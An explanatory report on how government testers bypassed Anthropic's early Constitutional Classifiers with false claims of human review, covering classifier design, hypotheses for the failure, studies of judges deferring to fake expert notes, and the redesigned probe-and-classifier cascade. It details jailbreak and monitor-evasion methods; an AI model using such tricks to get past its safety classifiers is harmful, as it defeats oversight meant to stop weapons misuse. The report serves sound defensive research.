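# False authorization claims as bypasses of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

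## What did the government testers find in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers?

Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that Anthropic runs alongside its chatbot, Claude, to monitor conversations and block dangerous content. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way past early versions of these classifiers. The testers could make the classifiers miss harmful material altogether by adding false annotations that a human review had taken place. Anthropic said it had patched the weakness. Nearly all public information about the finding comes from one short paragraph in Anthropic's blog post *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

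### What the classifiers guard against

Developers train language models such as Claude to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around that training. Anthropic's introductory post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) defines a jailbreak as an input designed to bypass a model's safety guardrails and force a harmful response. Some jailbreaks use very long prompts, and others change the style of the writing, for example with unusual capitalisation. A jailbreak that works for one question may fail for another.

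A universal jailbreak is more serious because anyone who has one effectively has an unguarded model. The technical paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines it as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers.

Anthropic worries about universal jailbreaks mainly because of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that experts the company consulted thought an AI model would contribute to such a weapon mostly by helping with long processes that need repeated exchanges. A companion document, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), estimates that this would take dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. A novice cannot check the answers, so a jailbreak that works only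 occasionally is of limited use to them, while a universal jailbreak could help them through the whole process. The classifiers are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, although they often do.

AI Safety Level 3 is a tier of protection in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards a model needs. It becomes mandatory once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under it in May 2025 as a precaution. The model's *System Card* (2025) says the company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out. Constitutional Classifiers were central to the new protections and at first covered only biological weapons.

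### How the first generation worked

The system that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025 starts from a constitution, a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate the classifiers' training examples, but the classifiers do not use it when they classify a conversation.

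A helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to help but not to refuse, generates questions across all the categories and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Data augmentation then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, alone or in combination. The researchers also had a helpful-only model devise new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and trained on those too. The method is appealing largely because it is fast. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can amend the constitution, generate new examples and retrain without collecting data by hand.

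Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data, both of them language models. The input classifier reads the incoming conversation inside a text template that describes the task, and classifies it by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It checks for forbidden requests and for attempts to agree on a code with Claude. Catching those attempts matters because the output classifier receives only Claude's answer and might not detect a coded one.

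The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it. After each token it estimates p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ), the probability, given the first k tokens, that the complete answer is harmful. During training, the researchers used binary cross-entropy to penalise the gap between each estimate and the finished answer's label, and added a weighted next-token-prediction term as a regulariser. As training went on, they shifted from comparing the label with the estimate at each token to comparing it with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, where the answer stops once the score passes a threshold, whatever Claude would have written next.

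The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. When the researchers re-ran a sample of attacks from their human testers, about 14% succeeded against a model with only ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests on an improved version of the system, which they built on the smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku and aimed at chemical weapons. With classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. These results are for an older system, which Anthropic now calls its first generation. The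 tests also used attacks written in advance, whereas the government testers could study the classifiers and adapt.

### Who tested the classifiers, and when

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and, according to Tom's Hardware, took its present name in June 2025. Its British counterpart, AISI, also dropped the word "safety" from its name that year. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI says its specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to deliberately make learning systems fail, look for vulnerabilities together with the companies that build the models. The companies take part voluntarily.

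In August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to give feedback in close collaboration with its British partner. The earliest public record of government work on the classifiers themselves is from January 2025, when Sharma and colleagues thanked UK AISI and two private firms in their paper for red-teaming prototypes, which means making authorised attempts to break them in order to find weaknesses.

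Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, both under the same tier of protection. Anthropic says both institutes evaluated several versions of the classifiers on "models like" these two before deployment, and that their testers found vulnerabilities before and after deployment.

Anthropic published its account on 12 September 2025. On the same day, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), about its own work with the two institutes, and AISI published a short companion piece. NIST followed on 25 September with *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Neither institute added technical detail, and both referred readers to the companies' posts. The institutes have therefore confirmed that they did the work, but only Anthropic has described what they found.

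### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic wrote that "specific annotations, like falsely claiming human review had occurred, could bypass classifier detection entirely". The word "like" indicates that the false review claim was one example among an unstated number of annotations. "Entirely" describes how completely detection failed when a bypass worked, not how often bypasses worked.

Anthropic classifies the finding as prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as instructions its designer did not intend. The finding doesn't quite fit that definition, because a statement that someone has reviewed a text is not, on its face, an instruction.

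The false review claim is also unusual because it targets the classifier, the model that decides whether to let the exchange continue. The attacker is the person who wants the forbidden answer. In the more familiar form of prompt injection, which Anthropic describes in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, an attacker uses a pop-up or hidden text to try to divert an AI agent working on a computer from what its user asked. There the assistant is the target and the user is among the victims. The news site CyberScoop blurred this distinction in *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* when it reported attacks on safety protections "within Claude", whereas Anthropic located the weakness in its early classifiers.

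To get an answer, an attacker who got past the classifiers would presumably also have needed a way around Claude's own training to refuse. Anthropic does not call the false review claim a universal jailbreak, although it uses the term for three other findings in the same post.

Anthropic already knew that prompt injection could help people jailbreak a classifier-guarded Claude. In February 2025, it had opened such a system to the public for a week. Four participants got Claude to answer all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic listed prompt injection among the most successful strategies. It did not specify whether those injections worked on Claude or on the classifiers.

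The September post describes four other findings: a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful interactions and led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, requests disguised with ciphers and character substitutions, universal jailbreaks that split harmful strings into harmless-looking pieces, and an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

### What Anthropic left out

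Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" collectively, so outsiders do not know whether CAISI, AISI or both found the flaw. The company also did not say which version failed, or whether the fault lay in the input classifier, the output classifier or both. The fault's location matters for judging severity, because the input classifier did most of the blocking in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, and a flaw there would have left the output classifier to catch what came through. Placing an annotation in Claude's own answer would be a different attack, because the attacker would first have to get Claude to write it.

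Anthropic's September post includes no success rate or count of attempts. It is also unclear whether the annotations ever worked on the classifiers that guarded Claude for the public. The phrase "early classifiers" suggests prototypes, but Anthropic did not specify which of the five findings came before deployment and which came after. In May 2025 Anthropic had reported that its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) and other red-teaming had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had remedies for all of them. It is unclear from the September post whether the false review claim was one of these. Anthropic wrote that it had patched the vulnerabilities but did not describe how.

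OpenAI was more specific on the same day. It credited CAISI with finding two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, gave a success rate of about 50% for the complete attack, and said it had fixed the problem within one business day. The cases differ, since OpenAI was describing a chain that included conventional software flaws, and Anthropic had good reason to withhold the wording of an annotation that defeats a weapons safeguard. But naming the institute or giving a rough success rate would hardly have helped an attacker.

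No fuller account appears to have been published by early October 2026. Anthropic's successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), introduces a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it, and cites attacks that disguise the model's output as one reason for the change. The posts that AISI listed on its blog between July and September 2026 cover simulated supply-chain attacks, cheating in evaluations and the red-teaming of companies' internal monitors; none names the 2025 finding as its subject. Relations between the parties have also changed. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, presumably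 AISI.

Anthropic's example also claims only that a human has already reviewed the content, not that anyone has given permission. "False authorization claim", a term Anthropic did not use in the post, covers any untrue statement of review, approval or permission in the text that a safeguard reads. A classifier that can be bypassed by one such statement may well be vulnerable to others, but that is a generalisation from a single published example.

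## Why could a false claim of human review change a classifier's verdict?

Anthropic has not explained why a false claim of human review could get past its classifiers, so any explanation has to rely on its published designs and on measurements of similar models. Three explanations are plausible. The classifier may have followed the claim as an instruction, it may have counted the claim as evidence that the text was harmless, or its training may not have prepared it for this kind of text. More than one could be true, and each would require a different fix.

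### How the input classifier reads a conversation

In an appendix to their January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues printed the template for the version of the input classifier that looks for chemical-weapons content. The classifiers first used with Claude Opus 4 covered biological weapons, and Anthropic may have revised the template between versions, so the government testers may have encountered a different template.

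The template first describes in ordinary language what the classifier should look for: chemical-weapons content and attempts to set up a code. It then warns that users may disguise a request, for example by burying it in harmless text or presenting it as fiction. The classifier should flag anything unintelligible, but not innocent conversations with nothing odd about them.

The system inserts the whole conversation after the description, between a pair of tags. The rest of the template contains a question about whether any part of the conversation was harmful, the two permitted answers, and the opening words that both answers share. The next word is the verdict, and the system can compare its probability with a threshold.

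Sharma and colleagues also tried a version that gave its verdict as a number from an added layer, called a value head. Predicting a word worked better, especially for the input classifier. They suggest that predicting a word makes fuller use of what the model learned about language in its original training, and that the description of the task helps too. The model's understanding of language could also explain its weakness to false claims of human review. It processes such a claim along with the rest of the text and may predict a different next word because of it, while a filter that searched for banned words would be unaffected.

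Anthropic's instructions and the user's text reach the model as one stream of tokens. The tags that mark where the conversation starts and stops are also tokens. Nothing in the published design prevents the text between them from affecting the verdict the way the instructions do.

The template also includes instructions to interpret the conversation in the context of any preceding system prompt and to check that prompt for harmful content. Using this context is sensible when an honest developer wrote the system prompt, since the same question can be innocent in one product and suspicious in another, but the developer may be an attacker. The template's examples of disguise do not include a claim that someone has already reviewed or approved the material.

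### The claim as an instruction

If the classifier treated the text in the slot as part of its instructions, a note about human review could have acted as an instruction to skip the check. This explanation best fits Anthropic's description of the finding as prompt injection.

Conventional software reduces this danger by keeping executable code separate from data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models have no built-in equivalent. A model has to infer from context which words to follow as instructions and which to process only as data.

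*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a way to measure how well models make this distinction. The test gives a model a task and some data to work on, and adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to one or the other. If the model follows the probe, its output contains a telltale word called a witness. Among the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the task, the score is the share where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. A model that always follows instructions in the task and never follows them in the data would score 100%.

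One prompt in that study resembles Anthropic's template. It puts the data between tags and tells the model not to follow any instructions there. Zverev and colleagues report that none of the models they tested reliably separated instructions from data, and that neither better prompts nor fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) solved the problem.

Zverev and colleagues changed the model's architecture instead. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so the same word is represented differently in an instruction than in a document. They tested the method on 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. The comparison models had ordinary architectures but the same fine-tuning, with special tokens and a prompt that marked which text was data. The new method raised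 separation scores by 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, the smallest gain, and by 44.1 points for Mistral 7B, the largest. It also made the models harder to attack, although injected instructions still succeeded 28.1% of the time on average on one benchmark, down from 45.6%.

This kind of repair would suit a classifier, because the system can already distinguish the tokens in Anthropic's template from those in the conversation. How much the classifiers needed it is less clear. These experiments used small general-purpose models, while Anthropic trained its input classifier specifically to judge the text inserted into the template. That training may have taught it to ignore commands in that text, but no published test has measured this.

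Separating instructions from data wouldn't fully solve the problem either. A classifier's verdict has to depend on the conversation it is judging, so the classifier could correctly treat a claim of human review as data and still count it as evidence that the conversation is harmless.

### The claim as evidence

In ordinary documents, a note saying that someone has reviewed the text is usually true, and its author seldom has much reason to lie. A model that learned from such documents might reasonably associate review notes with acceptable content. Relying on that association would be a mistake when the author could be an attacker.

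Bayes' rule shows how large the effect could be. It updates the odds that a conversation is harmful as follows:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | harmful) ÷ P(claim | harmless)

P(claim | harmful) is the chance that a harmful conversation contains a claim of human review, and P(claim | harmless) is the chance that a harmless one does.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a request 20-to-1 odds of being harmful, a probability of about 95%. It then processes a claim that a human has reviewed the material. If it treats such claims as 100 times more likely in harmless text than in harmful text, the odds fall to 0.2 to 1, or about 17%. A system that blocks conversations above 50% would now allow the same request.

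The factor of 100 is wrong if attackers write the claim as often as honest users do. The claim is then no evidence either way, and the odds that the writer is an attacker should stay at 20 to 1. If attackers learned that the claim worked and began to use it five times as often as honest users, it would become a reason for suspicion, and the odds should rise to 100 to 1.

The fix is therefore for the classifier to give no weight to any claim it cannot verify. Genuine exemptions can still be allowed if they reach the system through a channel that users cannot write to.

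Several studies have found that language models give too much weight to such claims when they act as judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to Anthropic's case, tested two Claude models and two open-weight models. Each judge had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could use tools to inspect the results. The researchers recorded the judge's verdict on about 980 tasks, then repeated the test with a one-sentence note saying that an expert had already screened the work and reached the opposite verdict.

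The note led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without it, at 76.3%, but its accuracy dropped to 47.0% when the notes contradicted its correct verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 66.8%. For a safety classifier, the relevant error is passing something it should have rejected. Given a false note that failed work had succeeded, the judges reversed between 12% and 28% of their correct rejections, depending on the model.

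Brown and colleagues also tested which kinds of note had the most influence. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge which errors from a list an agent had made, then measured how many of the remaining errors it would add because of a note. A note stating as fact that the errors were present led the judge to add 65% of them. A command to treat them as present led it to add 46%, and a note that only asked it to check for them led it to add 22% to 24%. This favours the idea that models take such claims as evidence, at least in this setting. The experiment only indirectly tests the instruction explanation, because none of the notes simply ordered the judge to return a particular verdict.

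Attributing a claim to a person also seems to influence models. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models chose between two labeled answers, and the researchers swapped the labels. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, while swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), identical claims influenced models much more when attributed to human experts than to friends or other language models, even though the claims were uninformative on average.

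These results make it plausible that a classifier would give weight to a false review claim, but their percentages do not carry over to Anthropic's classifiers. The judges were general-purpose models working from a prompt, whereas Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers for one task, on data that included known jailbreaks. They also built the chemical-weapons version from a Claude model with only its initial training on text, because starting from a model trained as an assistant gave worse results. They suspected that assistant training had already shaped what the model treated as harmful, in ways that conflicted with the constitution. Any tendency to defer to people that comes from assistant training would be weaker in such a classifier, though the initial training could still lead it to give weight to review notes.

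The position of the claim also differs. Brown and colleagues put the note in the judge's system prompt for their main results. The equivalent place in Anthropic's design is the text around the slot, and an attacker cannot edit that text. When Brown and colleagues moved the note into the record of the agent's work, which is closer to the position of a claim inside a conversation, its effect on the list of errors fell from 77% to 43%.

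The judges could investigate and reason before they answered, while the input classifier gives its verdict in a single word. It is hard to say which is safer, because in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the cases where a note misled a Claude judge, the judge had stated the right conclusion before deferring to the supposed expert.

The comparison would be much closer if the testers' "early versions" included classifiers without fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues say they first tried prompted classifiers, which are general-purpose models working from written instructions, and had outside partners attack them. Anthropic has not said whether the classifier that the government testers bypassed with the false review claim was of this type.

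A one-line warning can reduce the effect in general-purpose judges. When Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%. However, the share of the judge's mistakes that a correct note fixed also fell, from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note they would use, so it might work less well against a claim that nobody had anticipated.

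### A gap in the training data

If none of the harmful examples in the training data contained a claim of human review, the classifier was not directly trained to handle one. Developers could fix this by adding harmful conversations that contain such claims and labeling them as harmful.

The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked most of the attacks held out of their training data, so a classifier can catch an attack without having trained on an example of it. Still, Sharma and colleagues found that training on a wider range of altered examples generally made the classifiers more robust.

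The problem would be worse if claims of review resembled the harmless training data. When the researchers left out the synthetic harmless examples, robustness fell sharply because the classifier could less clearly tell where harmless content ended. They also excluded automatically generated attacks from the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too similar to forbidden content and made the data noisier. The paper does not mention whether any of the harmless data contained reviewers' notes.

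Suppose, again with invented numbers, that notes claiming human review appeared in one of every 1,000 harmless training examples and one of every 100,000 harmful ones. The classifier could then learn the same mistaken factor of 100 used in the earlier calculation. Both explanations would be correct, because it would be treating the claim as evidence due to a flaw in its training data. It could also have learned to trust such notes in its original training, before it saw any of Anthropic's examples.

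Adding examples could correct the error from either source. But examples of one type of claim might not teach the classifier to ignore others, such as a claim that someone had given permission.

### Why the public record cannot decide

All three explanations predict the bypass that Anthropic reported. Anthropic's term "prompt injection" suggests that the classifier treated the claim as an instruction, but the company's only example is a statement of fact. Experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that the classifier treated it as evidence, though they tested different models on different tasks.

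Researchers could narrow the possibilities by taking the same harmful conversations and adding a claim of human review to one set, a direct command to another, and an irrelevant note in a similar format to a third. If the command worked as well as the claim, the classifier was probably following instructions. If only the claim worked, the classifier was more likely treating it as evidence. If the irrelevant note had an effect, that would suggest the format itself was unfamiliar or looked harmless. Researchers would also need to search the training data to find out where any misplaced trust in such claims came from. Anthropic gave the government testers direct access to classifier scores, so they were able to make such comparisons, but neither they nor Anthropic has published any.

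Knowing which classifier failed would also help identify the cause. The instruction explanation best fits the input classifier, which receives the conversation inside a set of written instructions. In the published design, the output classifier receives only Claude's answer and scores it with a value head, so if a claim worked there, the cause would more likely be misplaced trust or a gap in training.

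Even a description of the patch might not show why the bypass worked. Retraining on examples of false review claims could teach a classifier to stop following them as instructions, to stop treating them as true, or simply to recognise them, and any of these changes would remove the bypass.

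## What did Anthropic change, and does it cover this kind of attack?

Anthropic patched the bypass that used false review claims and separately redesigned its classifiers. It has not published a test of either change against false authorization claims, so we can only infer how far the protection extends.

### The patch

In September 2025, Anthropic wrote only that it had "patched" the prompt injection vulnerabilities, which included the false review claims. The redesign was a response to a different problem, a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic wrote that "rather than simply patching this individual exploit", it had restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. This suggests that "patched" meant a narrower fix, although Anthropic may not have chosen the word carefully.

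One way Anthropic could patch a classifier is to retrain it on harmful conversations that contain false review claims. The training data would probably also need harmless conversations with review notes, or the classifier might learn to treat any mention of a review as suspicious.

Anthropic could instead change the rules, either by amending the constitution or by adding a warning to the input classifier's template. An amendment would take effect only after Anthropic generated new training examples and retrained the classifiers, while a warning would reach the input classifier directly.

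Ordinary software could also remove or mark suspicious annotations before the classifier receives the text. This is quick to build, but a filter that searches for particular wording fails when an attacker rewords the claim.

Anthropic did not say which method it used. The best method depends on which of the three explanations for the bypass is correct. A good test of any patch would use claims that differ from the original in wording, supposed reviewer, and whether they assert a review or a permission. If only the original claim stopped working, the patch would have fixed one example of a wider problem.

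### How the redesigned system works

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the redesign, starts from a general weakness of the first generation, which judged questions and answers separately. Attackers could therefore split or disguise harmful content so that it was recognisable only from the whole exchange. The paper thanks CAISI and AISI for testing versions of the system. It does not attribute the redesign to the encoded jailbreak in Anthropic's September post, but the problems are similar enough that a connection is likely.

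The researchers first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the user's prompt alone, then judges each new batch of tokens in Claude's answer along with everything before it. This required no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when it was given the answer too. The researchers dropped the separate output classifier to keep the system simple. Costs rose by about 50% because a larger model now had to check the answers.

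To reduce the computation required, Anthropic built a two-stage cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one screened all traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. Flagged traffic gets a second check instead of a refusal, so the smaller classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users.

The final version replaces that smaller classifier with a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads Claude's internal activations. These are the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes a token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

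p(harmful | first t tokens) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the researchers estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

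Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests. Each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token as it arrives, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The researchers averaged the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. They then weighted the error at each position by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t and the sum runs over all scored positions. Positions with high scores dominate. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty even if the exchange later becomes harmful, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs it heavily.

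In use, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system also runs an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, the natural logarithms of the odds that the exchange is harmful. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Google DeepMind independently published a very similar design in the same month, which suggests that the combination is a sensible engineering choice, regardless of its effect on false claims.

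### How much stronger it is

Anthropic offered outsiders rewards to attack four versions of the system. Attackers looked for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for at least six of the questions, it got answers that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's on a checklist of relevant details.

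The "expected" column below multiplies the number of queries each later system received by the first-generation rate of 13 findings in 695,000 queries. The other figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Expected at first-generation rate | Relative computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
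| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 4.2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 10.6 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is large and clear, but the evidence for better robustness rests on very few findings. If the exchange classifier were no better than the first-generation design, there would still be about a 21% chance of two or fewer findings. If the production system were no better, there would be about a 12% chance of one or none.

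The evidence of improvement is stronger when the three newer systems are combined, with 8 findings in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally strong, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer ones would arise only about 5% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because it treats every query as an independent chance of success when one persistent attacker may send thousands.

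The tests also differed in ways that could affect the results. The first-generation design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers doubt that switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they also replaced half the questions and offered higher bounties for universal jailbreaks and lower ones for partial jailbreaks, so attackers may have reported fewer partial successes.

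No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not identify them. Anthropic had credited government testers with an automated attack system a few months earlier, so those testers may have been among the experts. The bounty result therefore does not show that a well-equipped team would fail. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the production system.

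In its general summary of the paper, Anthropic says the production system reduced refusals of harmless queries by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is the increase in refusals from the January 2025 tests, which was not statistically significant. The reduction is only about 32% when compared with the 0.073% that Anthropic later measured for a first-generation system on production traffic. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the production system did.

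### Would the new system resist a false review claim?

None of these results isolates false review claims. The design offers reasons for both optimism and doubt.

An exchange classifier receives Claude's answer as well as the claim that someone has reviewed the material. If Claude has begun to write dangerous instructions, the claim does not hide them. An input classifier has to judge the request before Claude answers, when there is less evidence to weigh against the claim.

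However, the exchange classifier in the first experiment was the existing input classifier used in a new way, so any tendency to trust false claims would have carried over unless the patch had already removed it. The redesign also removed a form of protection, because the exchange classifier receives any claim in the user's message every time it checks the answer, which the old output classifier never did.

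Anthropic argues that probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can manipulate Claude's final output much more easily than its internal representations. Experiments by Brown and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. Claude judges misled by a false expert note had often stated the right conclusion before deferring to the note. A probe might detect that a model has recognised the harm even when its answer doesn't show it.

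But Claude's activations reflect everything it has processed, including any false claim. Anthropic also trained its experimental probes on labels from another Constitutional Classifier, so a probe could learn that classifier's mistakes. Anthropic measured the probe's robustness on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, which are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can adapt.

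Combining the two scores should help if a claim fools only one of the classifiers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe and the exchange classifier both give a request a score of 3, equivalent to a 95% probability of harm. A false claim then lowers the exchange classifier's score to −2 but leaves the probe's at 3. The combined score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.75, or about 68%, so a system that blocks above 50% would still block the answer. If the claim lowered the exchange classifier's score to −5, the combined probability would be about 35% and the answer would go through.

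A false claim that kept the probe's score below the threshold would be more serious, because the system would then never run the second classifier. The researchers found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, so a single trick may be less likely to work on both the probe and an external classifier. They did not report whether this holds for false authorization claims.

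The new system probably resists false review claims better than the one that failed, mainly because it evaluates the answer in context and combines two different types of classifier. It still cannot check whether a claim is true.

### Recording permission outside the conversation

Some people have permission to ask questions that a classifier would block. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might send the same words, and a classifier could not determine which of them was telling the truth about a review, however much text it was trained on. A safer system would look up the account in a record that users cannot edit.

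Exemptions matter more as classifiers become stricter. Anthropic says it set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that the classifiers would block more benign and low-risk requests so that it could be more confident they would catch harmful ones. This gives users whose legitimate work is close to what the classifiers block more reason to seek an exemption, or to try to talk their way past the classifier.

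Anthropic plans to rely on more than classifiers. Its May 2025 safeguards report lists access controls separately from real-time classifiers and offline monitoring. Anthropic also lets some outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it asks all of them to commit to a set of best practices. It is less clear who can now get an exemption from the biological classifiers, or what evidence they must provide.

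An exemption granted outside the conversation can also fail, and on a much larger scale than a false claim. The Next Web covered one such failure in August 2026, based on a Risk Report that Anthropic had published the day before. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

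The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that many of those vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", a category in its scheme for chemical and biological risks. It adds that a vendor could probably have hired such a person before April 2026.

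Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent through the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. This is somewhat reassuring, but the review depended on a language model's judgment of text, some of which an attacker could have written.

Anthropic's system applied a genuine permission setting to people it was never meant to cover, so they could use this gap without deceiving a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had warned in January that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks and make even a perfect classifier ineffective. Moving permission out of the conversation prevents users from inventing it, but the company still has to check who holds it and limit what it turns off. Logging should continue for exempt accounts, since it may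 be the only way to discover that an exemption was applied to the wrong people.

Anthropic has since said it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. These controls address a related danger, but the company described them in connection with security incidents during testing, which were separate from the contractor gap.

### Asking Claude to assess the conversation

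In October 2026, Anthropic described another layer of protection, called self-assessment. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. This step takes little extra compute because the system already holds the processed conversation in memory.

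Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that on Claude Fable 5 the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. They say that since Anthropic began using the method in June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

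A false-positive rate of 1% would be too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, then in a million conversations the method would flag about 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 9,990 harmless ones, so only around 7% of flags would be correct. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment does not block anything by itself and that Anthropic still relies on its existing safeguards for blocking.

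Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, but it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). The article explains that a live block shows attackers which messages trigger it, so they can keep rewording them until one gets through, whereas a background check gives them no such signal. The system groups flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to Anthropic's safety team.

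This arrangement could help against false authorization claims. Getting help with a weapon would take many exchanges, so even if a claim fooled the assessor most of the time, the assessor might still flag enough exchanges for a person to notice.

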